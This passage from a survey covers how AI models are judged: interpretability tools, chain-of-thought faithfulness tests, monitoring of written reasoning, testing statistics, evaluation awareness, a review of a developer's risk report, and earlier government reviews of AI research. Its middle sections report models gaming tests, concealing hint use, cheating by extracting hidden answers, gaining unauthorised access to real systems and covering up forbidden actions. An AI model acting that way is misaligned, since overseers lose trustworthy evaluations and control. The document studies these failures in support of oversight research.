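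The comparison was fair for that job, but it favoured probes because it supplied labelled examples. A probe needs these, so someone must already know what to look for. Autoencoders are attractive mainly because they might reveal something nobody thought to label.

The auditing contest, in which AI auditors searched for a model's hidden motive, comes closer to testing this. Researchers had trained the model to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers, such as a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate. Autoencoders did not reliably help the auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the autoencoders found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's odd habits. The activation-to-text tool found that idea, but it had an advantage because it started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights contained the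 same knowledge. The tool did not help when the auditors could search only the documents from the first stage of training, where a plain text search soon found the source of the behaviour.

### How far to trust the text descriptions

Some claims in a description are easy to check because they concern the text that the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of these claims were false, and that this share did not fall as training continued. The descriptions got themes right more often than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

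A good reconstruction does not guarantee a good description. The tool for Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less accurately than the tools for two smaller models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether descriptions contained known information. This comparison is rough because the models differ. The results were more reassuring about whether the two halves of the tool had developed a private code. They probably had not, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstructions.

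Claims about what a model thinks are harder to check. The researchers used the tool to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test, then made changes that should raise or lower that suspicion. More realistic prompts tended to reduce the signs, and steering the model's activations towards test awareness increased them. The tool flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, which on inspection were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

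These results support using the tool to compare situations, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against treating its percentages as measurements of belief. A negative result is even weaker evidence. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model wrote about being tested more often than the tool detected it. The tool examined only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, but it found no sign even in tokens next to the written remark. The tool's descriptions sound like an inner monologue, but this style is not evidence of anything, because it comes partly from the text the tool first learned from, in which another Claude model imagined such thoughts (Dubach, 2026, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*).

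Despite these limits, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use the tool to look for unspoken suspicions of this kind in audits of models before release.

### One claim, five tests

Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often choose examples that favor their explanations, leave out simple baselines and reward explanations for being persuasive. They propose judging every explanation on five dimensions. The table applies these to the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 already had a plan to end the second line of the carrot couplet with "rabbit" when it reached the end of the first.

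| Dimension | What it asks | How the rabbit claim does |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the parts that the method picks out affect behaviour as much as it predicts? | Partly. Editing the plan worked about half the time, but the description gave no prediction of the size of the effect. |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do those parts explain? | Unclear. Descriptions capture 60–80% of the variation in activations on general text, which is a different question. |
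| Stability | Does the result survive new random seeds, other settings and rephrased prompts? | Promising. Another method found the same plan in an older Claude model. The edit itself used one couplet and one layer. |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | The edit affected the rhyme, but it might have made the word "mouse" likelier in any context. |
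| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people to predict or correct the model? | The description is easy to read and pointed to the right rhyme, but it also quoted verse that was not in the prompt. |

A simple experiment could settle the doubt about "mouse" by making the same edit in a couplet about trains and measuring its specificity. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. Suppose the edit raises the share of lines ending in "mouse" by 50 percentage points in the carrot couplet. If it does the same in the train couplet, the specificity is 50/(50 + 50), or 0.5. If it has no effect there, the specificity is 1.

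Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this weakness and ran an experiment that avoids it. They told the model in its instructions that it would be rewarded for even numbers, then asked for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation and steered the model with the resulting difference. This increased odd answers more than random steering did, although the edit contained no instruction to produce odd numbers. Promoting a single word would not easily explain that result. The rabbit claim looks sound as a claim that a plan existed and influenced the line, but much weaker as an account of how the model wrote it.

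Running all five tests properly would be expensive, especially the studies with people. Barez and colleagues also accept that other formulas would be reasonable and that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary.

### Complete explanations, partial tools or neither

In their survey, Barez and colleagues examine whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They argue that it could, because behavioural tests may miss a model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test. But they write that it is unclear whether current interpretability methods are suitable or sufficient for such failures, and they treat interpretability as one safety method among many. They also describe ways it could do harm. A wrong explanation can create false confidence, a tool can fail after deployment, and attackers can exploit what researchers learn about a model's internals. Interpretability research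 can also take money from other safety work.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), arguing that years of work had produced little of practical value and that a system as complex as a large model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They wanted researchers to start from large-scale patterns in a model's representations, much as meteorologists study weather systems without following each molecule. They objected to building up from neurons and circuits, which doesn't rule out probes, steering and other tools that work on whole patterns of activation.

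Google DeepMind's team ended up fairly close to that position in practice. It argues for partial tools using examples like one in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it and found a misalignment rate of 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of activations associated with test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, said in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this case was one of those that had influenced him. The 8% is not a precise estimate, since subtracting the pattern only partly removed the awareness and may have disturbed other things. But the researchers were able to correct a badly misleading result without a full account of the model.

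Lindsey gives similar reasons for the Anthropic team's turn towards near-term safety work, and adds some that had become pressing by December 2026. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. OpenAI had also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

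People who still hope for a full explanation argue that the field gave up because of the wrong evidence. Cammarata argues that researchers turned to autoencoders because they believed neurons were too tangled to interpret. He traces that belief to an early image network whose flawed architecture made it messy, and to weak tools that made it look worse. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He now estimates that only 2–4% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B are not yet understood. One neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions until his team noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat". The tool had missed this because it analyzed only the text before each word.

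If he is right, much of the evidence against autoencoders does not count against studying the network itself. Two analysts who examine a model's own neurons at least start from the same list, whatever random seed they use. The reply is weaker on two other points. The figures from 2023 and 2026 cover different models and use different standards, and knowing each neuron's job does not explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. testingthewaters (*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026) finds the work on neurons persuasive but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs.

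The 95% accuracy that Cammarata's colleagues reported for their neuron descriptions needs a control, because features from untrained networks can also do well on this kind of test. Repeating the measurement on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of the 95% depends on what the model learned.

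## Evidence from what models write and do

People without access to a model's weights have to judge it by what it writes, including any reasoning it writes before answering, and by how it behaves in tests and ordinary use.

### Planting a hint

Nobody can directly compare a chain of thought with the process that produced the answer, because that process is unknown. Researchers get around this by adding a cause of their own. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The score is

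faithfulness rate = (switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

If hints changed 150 answers and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 60 of those cases, the rate would be 40%.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young repeated the experiment in *Lie to Me* (2026) on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. One kind of hint cited a Stanford professor who believed the wrong answer, and another looked like a leaked answer key. Overall, the models acknowledged the hints 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Bigger models were not reliably more faithful, and the kind of hint mattered more than size. Models acknowledged an answer key obtained without authorisation 79.4% of the time,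 but acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this version, nearly twice its earlier result, but the increase does not show that it had become more honest. Young's hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge, another language model, accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Scores also depend heavily on the counting method. The judge looked for reasoning that depended on the hint. A second method, which accepted any matching keyword and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, gave 82.6% on the same transcripts. For Qwen3.5-27B, the first method gave 68.3% and the second 98.9%.

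Some switches also happen by chance, and a model can't acknowledge a hint that had no effect. When Young added no text and only moved the target option to position A, 186 of 5,976 answers switched to it. If chance also accounted for 186 of the 650 cases with the "earlier conversation" hint, the acknowledgment rate among the rest would be about 50% rather than 35.5%. So these percentages can be used to rank models or hints within one experiment, but they are poor estimates of how often a model's reasoning is faithful in general.

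Commercial models have the same problem. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on medical questions. When a question included a wrong hint, the models gave the answer it suggested 74–85% of the time. Claude acknowledged the hint in 51% of the wrong-hint cases, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

How often models mention the hint also depends on whether one reads their reasoning or their final answers. By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested mentioned it in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in their final answers in about 28.6%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning in 93% of cases and never in its answers, so users who see only the answer would not know that the hint had played a part.

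### Reading the reasoning to catch problems

Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that an unfaithful chain of thought can still be worth monitoring. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next token. A longer calculation has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. A harmful plan that took many steps to work out would therefore probably leave traces that a monitor could read. Hints are an unusually hard test for monitoring, because a model can copy a professor's answer with hardly any calculation.

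Some of the evidence on reliability supports the argument. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave models groups of problems that people find easy and counted how often a model solved a whole group every time. When they cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic problems, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on problems about pictures. The written reasoning evidently helped the model solve the symbolic problems, but a monitor reading it would learn less about how the model had interpreted a picture.

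This doesn't prove that the words mean what they appear to mean, since extra tokens might help by giving the network more time to compute. Lanham and colleagues tested the words' role more directly on Claude models by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. Young reports that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile, because developers' ordinary decisions could end it. If developers penalise suspicious reasoning during training, a model can avoid the penalty by leaving that reasoning out of the text and behaving as before. Training that rewards only correct results does nothing to keep a model's reasoning readable. Developers could also adopt models that reason in activations instead of words, or build networks that can do dangerous calculations without writing anything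 down.

Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Monitoring can still catch a model whose reasoning mentions a forbidden action, but the absence of such a mention is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Asking a model about itself

Researchers can also ask a model afterwards how it reached an answer. The explanation can be wrong, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the one when adding two numbers, though it had not. It may also just repeat an explanation from the training text.

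Introspection is useful only if a model has some access to its own workings that an outsider lacks. Barez and colleagues call this privileged access and treat it as a hypothesis. This is hard to test. Kadavath and colleagues found that language models can often predict whether they will answer a question correctly, but an outsider who knew which questions are difficult might predict that too. A fair test would compare the model's predictions about itself with those another model makes about it after learning from its past answers.

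Researchers can also plant a concept in a model's internal activations, much as they plant hints in a prompt. In 2025 Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added the activation pattern for a particular concept and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. These correct reports are better evidence of introspection than a plausible explanation, because the prompt contained no clue to the concept. But the model missed the concept about 80% of the time, so its failure to report a thought is only weak evidence that the thought is absent.

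### How much a clean test record can prove

Evaluations don't require anyone to believe the model, but testers can score only its responses to the inputs they try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. A model could pass every test on a finite list and still fail badly on a prompt outside it. To conclude anything about untested prompts, testers must also make an assumption, usually that the tests are a random sample of the situations in which the model will be used.

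If a model's true failure rate is p, the probability that it passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.2% | 14% |
| 0.3% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 0.7% |

If a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3% at 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. In general, the limit after a run with no failures is about 3 divided by the number of tests. A service with a failure rate of 0.3% and ten million requests a day would fail 30,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

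Even that limit covers only inputs like the ones tested. If 1% of real requests are of a kind missing from the tests, and the model fails on half of those requests, its true failure rate is at least 0.5%, regardless of the test results. Running more of the same tests would lower the calculated limit without making the model safer.

Rare failures can be hard to find even in existing records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August 2026 a fourth case, from January, was found among them. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. About 98% of those transcripts showed no sign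 of internet access in the first scan, so dividing four by 481 million would not give a failure rate. All four cases came from tests by one outside partner, in which a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet although its instructions described a simulation with no internet access.

### Average scores and consistency

A model can do well on average and still be unreliable on individual tasks. Kelly and colleagues designed a benchmark to measure this, with 544 problems in 136 families. Each family has one original problem and three close variants, which might change a name, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The researchers ran every problem six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get a whole family right in 16 attempts, four on each version.

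Under this rule, a single mistake sharply lowers a model's consistency score. If a model answers a problem correctly in five of six attempts, the chance that four of those six attempts, picked at random, are all correct is 1/3. So a model that makes one mistake in 24 attempts at a family averages 96% but scores only 33% for consistency on that family.

The five best models answered 96–98% of problems correctly on a single try. Their consistency scores averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and 29.4 points on consistency. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from problems a model always got wrong, and the rest from problems it sometimes got right.

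The variants also suggest how closely a test has to resemble real use. When one of the 12 best models made any mistakes in a family, it usually made them on only one of the four variants and got the other three right on all six attempts at each. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three variants produced 11 wrong answers in total. A tester who had used only one of those three would have reported that the models could nearly always do the task.

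These percentages don't measure how often models fail at everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of a group of earlier models had got wrong. They also don't show that people are more consistent than models. Individuals solved 90.8% of the original problems, but each person tried a problem only once. The benchmark does show that models with almost the same score on the usual headline measure can differ greatly.

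### Leaked answers and cheating

A model can also score well on a test without using the ability the test is supposed to measure. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, but its answers have leaked into papers, blog posts and online discussions of code, where a model may find them while searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Keeping questions private helps, and Kelly and colleagues have published only about a fifth of theirs.

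Keeping test questions private does not stop a model from exploiting the test software. METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such cases. Counting them all as failures could understate what the model can do, while counting them as successes would credit it with work it had not done.

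Tests can also be too easy. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. METR still judged it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it needed other evidence for that judgment, including trends from earlier models and information from Anthropic.

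### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model with this ability may behave well only while it thinks someone is checking. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

Knowing it is being tested does not always make a model look safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was measuring. Telling a model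 only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose, or a false one, changed the results substantially and in opposite directions.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat. The line said that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave. With it, the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The drop for Fable 5.2 can be reconciled with the previous result if models respond mainly to what they think a test is for, since the added line was a strong clue to the purpose. The good behaviour may not extend far, because Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming test with exploitable flaws, though peralice calls all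 these findings tentative.

Counting how often a model recognises a test is therefore not enough to show how that awareness affects its behaviour. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found evidence that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. One way to measure the effect is to suppress the awareness and rerun the tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this requires access to the model's activations.

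### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers use this kind of evidence to argue that their models are safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, is low. It argues in part that Anthropic would very probably have noticed severe misalignment that affected a model's behaviour in most situations. For misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, Anthropic claims only that the expected harm is low. This distinction is reasonable, because tests are good at finding behaviour that turns up everywhere but often miss behaviour with a rare trigger. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

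In October 2026 METR published an assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

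The review was fairly brief and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact passages, although METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR's conclusions did not change. Better access would help, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. When a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has improved its aims or taught it to game the tests.

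A record of safe use has similar limits. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because weeks of public use had brought no major incident. An early version of that model had already broken into a real system in January, during one of the misconfigured cybersecurity tests, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. The incident shows that a serious failure can go unnoticed for months, even when the developer has the transcript. It does not contradict what METR wrote about public use, because it happened in testing.

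The case for low risk therefore depended mostly on what the models could not yet do. That case weakens as models improve, and Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

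## Earlier government reviews of AI research, 1966 to 2017

Governments commissioned reviews of AI research half a century before the *International AI Safety Report*. Two, from 1966 and 1973, evaluated whether the technology worked well enough to deserve more public money, and both are reputed to have destroyed the research they examined. A third, from 2017, covered deep learning and included the complaint that nobody could tell exactly how it worked, although it was already working well.

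### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

By the early 1960s, the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had funded research on machine translation, mostly from Russian, for about a decade. Experts disagreed strongly about its promise, so the three agencies asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. In 1964 the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that two committee members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

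ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) treats translation as a service the government buys, and compares machines with people on quality, speed and cost. Its best evidence on quality came from a 1965 study in which people read different English translations of the same Russian documents. The table shows how readers of machine translations did compared with readers of human ones. "Edited" means a person had corrected the machine's output.

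| Version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, unedited | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, unedited | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Many errors came from words with several meanings. One system translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics", because the word for "cell" also means "cage" and the word for "tissue" also means "fabric".

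Editing the output made machine translation expensive. The Air Force's system cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for the Air Force's own translators and $33 for contractors. The system's figure left out overheads and equipment, so it understated the full cost. Another government service, which used freelance translators, charged $16 per 1,000 English words and promised 50 pages in 15 days. The Air Force's system took an average of 109 days per document. There was also no shortage of translators. The freelance service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month.

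ALPAC concluded that useful machine translation did not exist and was not in prospect, but its first recommendation was to fund computational linguistics as a science, without judging it by its contribution to practical translation. The second was to improve translation itself, for instance with better ways of measuring quality and faster methods for human translators. According to a letter printed with the report, there was a fear that people who read the report on its own would cut funding for computational linguistics too. Pierce therefore added an estimate that the science needed $2.5 million to $3 million a year for four or five research centres.

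Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor but finds fault with some of ALPAC's methods. The committee printed samples from four then-current systems beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration, and remarked that the 1954 sentences were more readable. But the demonstration system was built to handle only a small set of sentences, while the newer systems, two of them still experimental, were translating ordinary scientific text. ALPAC also considered only the US government's need for translations from Russian, and ignored what international business might want.

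### Lighthill's three categories

In Britain, AI researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for a DEC-10, an expensive American computer that most of their US colleagues used. The decision was up to the Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science, which had some concerns about the cost, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an independent opinion of the whole field.

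Lighthill was an outsider to AI and had much less evidence than ALPAC. He spent two months reading the literature and drew on the work and comments of about fifty researchers, but had no equivalent of ALPAC's reading tests. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, puts the work at 39 full days and says Lighthill charged £12.60 a day. Agar also shows that the council gave Lighthill a "preliminary steer" on the supposedly independent report. Lighthill called the report a "highly personal view" in the published volume, *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

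He divided AI into three categories:

- Category A was advanced automation, which included reading printed characters, translating languages and proving theorems.
- Category C was the use of computers to study the central nervous system, including models of memory and vision.
- Category B was the bridge between them, which he identified with building robots. By a robot he meant a device that mimics human abilities, such as coordinating hand and eye or playing a game, without doing a useful job.

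Lighthill thought A and C had produced some respectable results, though fewer than researchers had promised. He was much more discouraged by B, and since only B connected the other two, he doubted that AI was a single field.

Lighthill's general explanation for the disappointments was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a program has ten options at each step, there are ten billion possible sequences of ten moves, and a computer that is 1,000 times faster can look only three moves further in the same time. The programs that coped best used knowledge supplied by people, such as an estimate of how close each position was to the goal. If these estimates reduce the options worth considering from ten to two, there are only 1,024 sequences of ten moves. One of Lighthill's examples of success was DENDRAL, which used a great deal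 of stored knowledge about chemistry to work out the structure of compounds from laboratory measurements. He regarded this dependence on human knowledge as a serious setback for the more ambitious versions of AI.

The combinatorial explosion was a real obstacle. During the 1970s, AI researchers found that many of their central problems belonged to a class for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But Lighthill's argument does not show that the knowledge has to come from people. AlphaGo, which beat leading human players at Go in 2016, combined search with neural networks that had learned from games which moves and positions were promising. Lighthill also thought machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach, but it later became a standard exercise for deep learning students.

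### The replies and the televised debate

The council published the report with replies from four researchers, who disagreed among themselves. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, largely agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, of Edinburgh, accepted that AI's main value was in explaining human thought, but said that Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory had the most to lose, was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified, hasty and unwilling to consult enough AI experts. Agar finds it ironic that Michie himself, in a 1965 survey of computing for the council, had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a question mark on the bar between them.

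The American AI pioneer John McCarthy objected to Lighthill's categories. In *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, he wrote that if they were taken seriously, "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". The categories left no room for what he considered AI's main scientific work, which was to study problem-solving in its own right, whether or not it had an application or resembled the brain. This objection is more damaging than Michie's because Lighthill judged category B largely by what it contributed to A and C, which is the wrong test if the work is a science of its own. Agar traces the disagreement to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research is closely tied to practical problems.

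In May 1973, eleven researchers at American institutions, including Stanford and MIT, wrote to Flowers about the report. In June the BBC held a televised debate at the Royal Institution in London, with Lighthill, Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory.

### Did the reviews cause the cuts?

The usual account is roughly right that the ALPAC report ended machine translation research in the United States. Its claim that the Lighthill report brought on an "AI winter" from 1974 to 1980 is doubtful outside Britain.

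Some American translation projects had stopped before ALPAC reported. According to Hutchins, work ended at the universities of Washington and Michigan in 1962 and at Harvard in 1964. Georgetown, whose system ALPAC criticised, had received no funding since 1963. Nelson (1967), reporting on ALPAC for the journal *Science*, found only a small number of projects left. Some work continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. ALPAC's well-known figure of $20 million spent over ten years was misleading because it included work on other things. Hutchins thinks US research on machine translation received closer to $12 million to $13 million.

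The decline had therefore begun before the report, but ALPAC probably made it deeper and much longer. Hutchins says that substantial US funding did not return for about twenty years, and that for years researchers found it almost shameful to admit an interest in machine translation. The poor translations of 1966 were good reason to doubt the systems of the time, but not to conclude that two decades of further research would be wasted.

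Lighthill's report did the most damage in Britain. An introduction to the online edition describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade. Britain did not attempt another major national effort until 1982. But the council may have wanted to make cuts before Lighthill wrote his report. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), writes that the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. That claim goes further than the "steer" in Agar's summary, but if Haigh is right, the report was partly a way to carry out a cut the council already wanted.

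The report's effect in the United States is even less clear. In 1973 Congress prohibited ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency and the largest funder of AI, from paying for work without a direct military purpose. Haigh attributes this law to Vietnam-era worries about military influence over universities, not to Lighthill's report. He also found that membership in SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, supposedly the worst years of the AI winter.

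Membership figures are a poor measure of funding, and Haigh acknowledges that the few leading laboratories that depended on ARPA may have suffered. Those laboratories also produced many of the people who later wrote memoirs of the field, which may be why the story of a general collapse became so popular. Still, the membership figures are hard to reconcile with a collapse across the whole field.

### JASON and the "ilities"

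By 2016, deep learning had made the old question of whether AI worked much less pressing. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) reported that neural networks had passed typical human performance in recognising faces and objects. JASON is a group of scientists that advises the US government. An assistant secretary of defense had asked it to explain the recent advances to technically trained readers, and to say how they related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with general human abilities. The panel ran no experiments and relied on published research and three days of unclassified briefings, mostly from academics.

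ALPAC had quoted Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, who expected adequate translations only once a machine could "understand" the text. JASON later worried instead about whether engineers could understand the machine. It summarised the attitude of deep learning's enthusiasts as a dogma, which included the principle that when a method works, "it is not necessary to understand why or how".

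JASON's main complaint was that deep learning was weak on what engineers call the "ilities", including reliability, maintainability, accountability and verifiability. It did not list explainability, but the difficulty of explaining networks was its main reason for expecting the others to be hard to achieve. The panel borrowed a scheme from the computer scientist Mary Shaw, in which a technology starts as a craft, becomes a commercial product made by trial and error, and turns into professional engineering only when a science supports it. Compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, had reached the third stage. JASON placed deep learning early in the second.

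Lighthill's report gives an example of what the third stage makes possible, an automatic landing system built with conventional control engineering. The aviation authority required a failure rate below one in ten million. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence by trials alone would take about 30 million landings without a failure, so the authority must have relied heavily on analysis of how the system worked. JASON doubted that anyone could provide a comparable analysis of a large neural network.

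### JASON's case that networks are unknowable

JASON distinguished the code that trains and runs a network from the parameters that training produces. It thought ordinary software engineering could deal with the code if developers made the effort. The parameters were harder because there are millions or billions of them and their values depend on the data, the order of the examples and the training algorithm. Two networks trained differently for the same job would probably give different outputs for unusual inputs. JASON wrote that this mass of numbers made it "impossible to really understand exactly how the network does what it does", and that the network's response to all possible inputs was therefore "unknowable".

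Its main illustration was an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a network fail, from work by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. A network identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. Gradients can show how the loss changes with each pixel as well as each weight, so the researchers used them to change the pixels very slightly in the directions that would increase the loss most. The picture still looked like a panda to people, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

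Tiny changes can have such a large effect because they add up. Suppose a neuron has three million inputs, one for each colour value in a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and its weights have an average size of 0.001. If every input changes by 0.007 in the direction that raises the neuron's total, the total rises by

3,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.007 = 21

With three inputs instead of three million, it would rise by 0.000021. JASON had this sort of behaviour in mind when it warned that intuitions from two or three dimensions are misleading in millions of dimensions.

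The example supports the warning about reliability better than the claim that understanding is impossible. It shows that a network can classify one picture correctly and misclassify another that looks identical, a failure that no average test score would reveal. But Goodfellow's team found the failure by calculation, so the network was not entirely opaque to them. The modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied also shows that a network made of many learned numbers can sometimes be explained, though it was far smaller than the networks JASON was discussing. The report's summary is more careful than the chapter, saying only that people "currently" have very little intuition about how these networks fail.

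The step from "impossible to understand" to "unknowable" also confuses how a network computes its answers with how it will behave on untested inputs. Nobody can test a network on every possible picture. Many conventional programs also have too many possible inputs to test, even though an engineer can read every line of their code. Knowing the mechanism helps because it can justify conclusions about whole classes of untested inputs. JASON's claim would have been easier to defend if it had said that nobody could yet draw such conclusions about large networks, which is still true.

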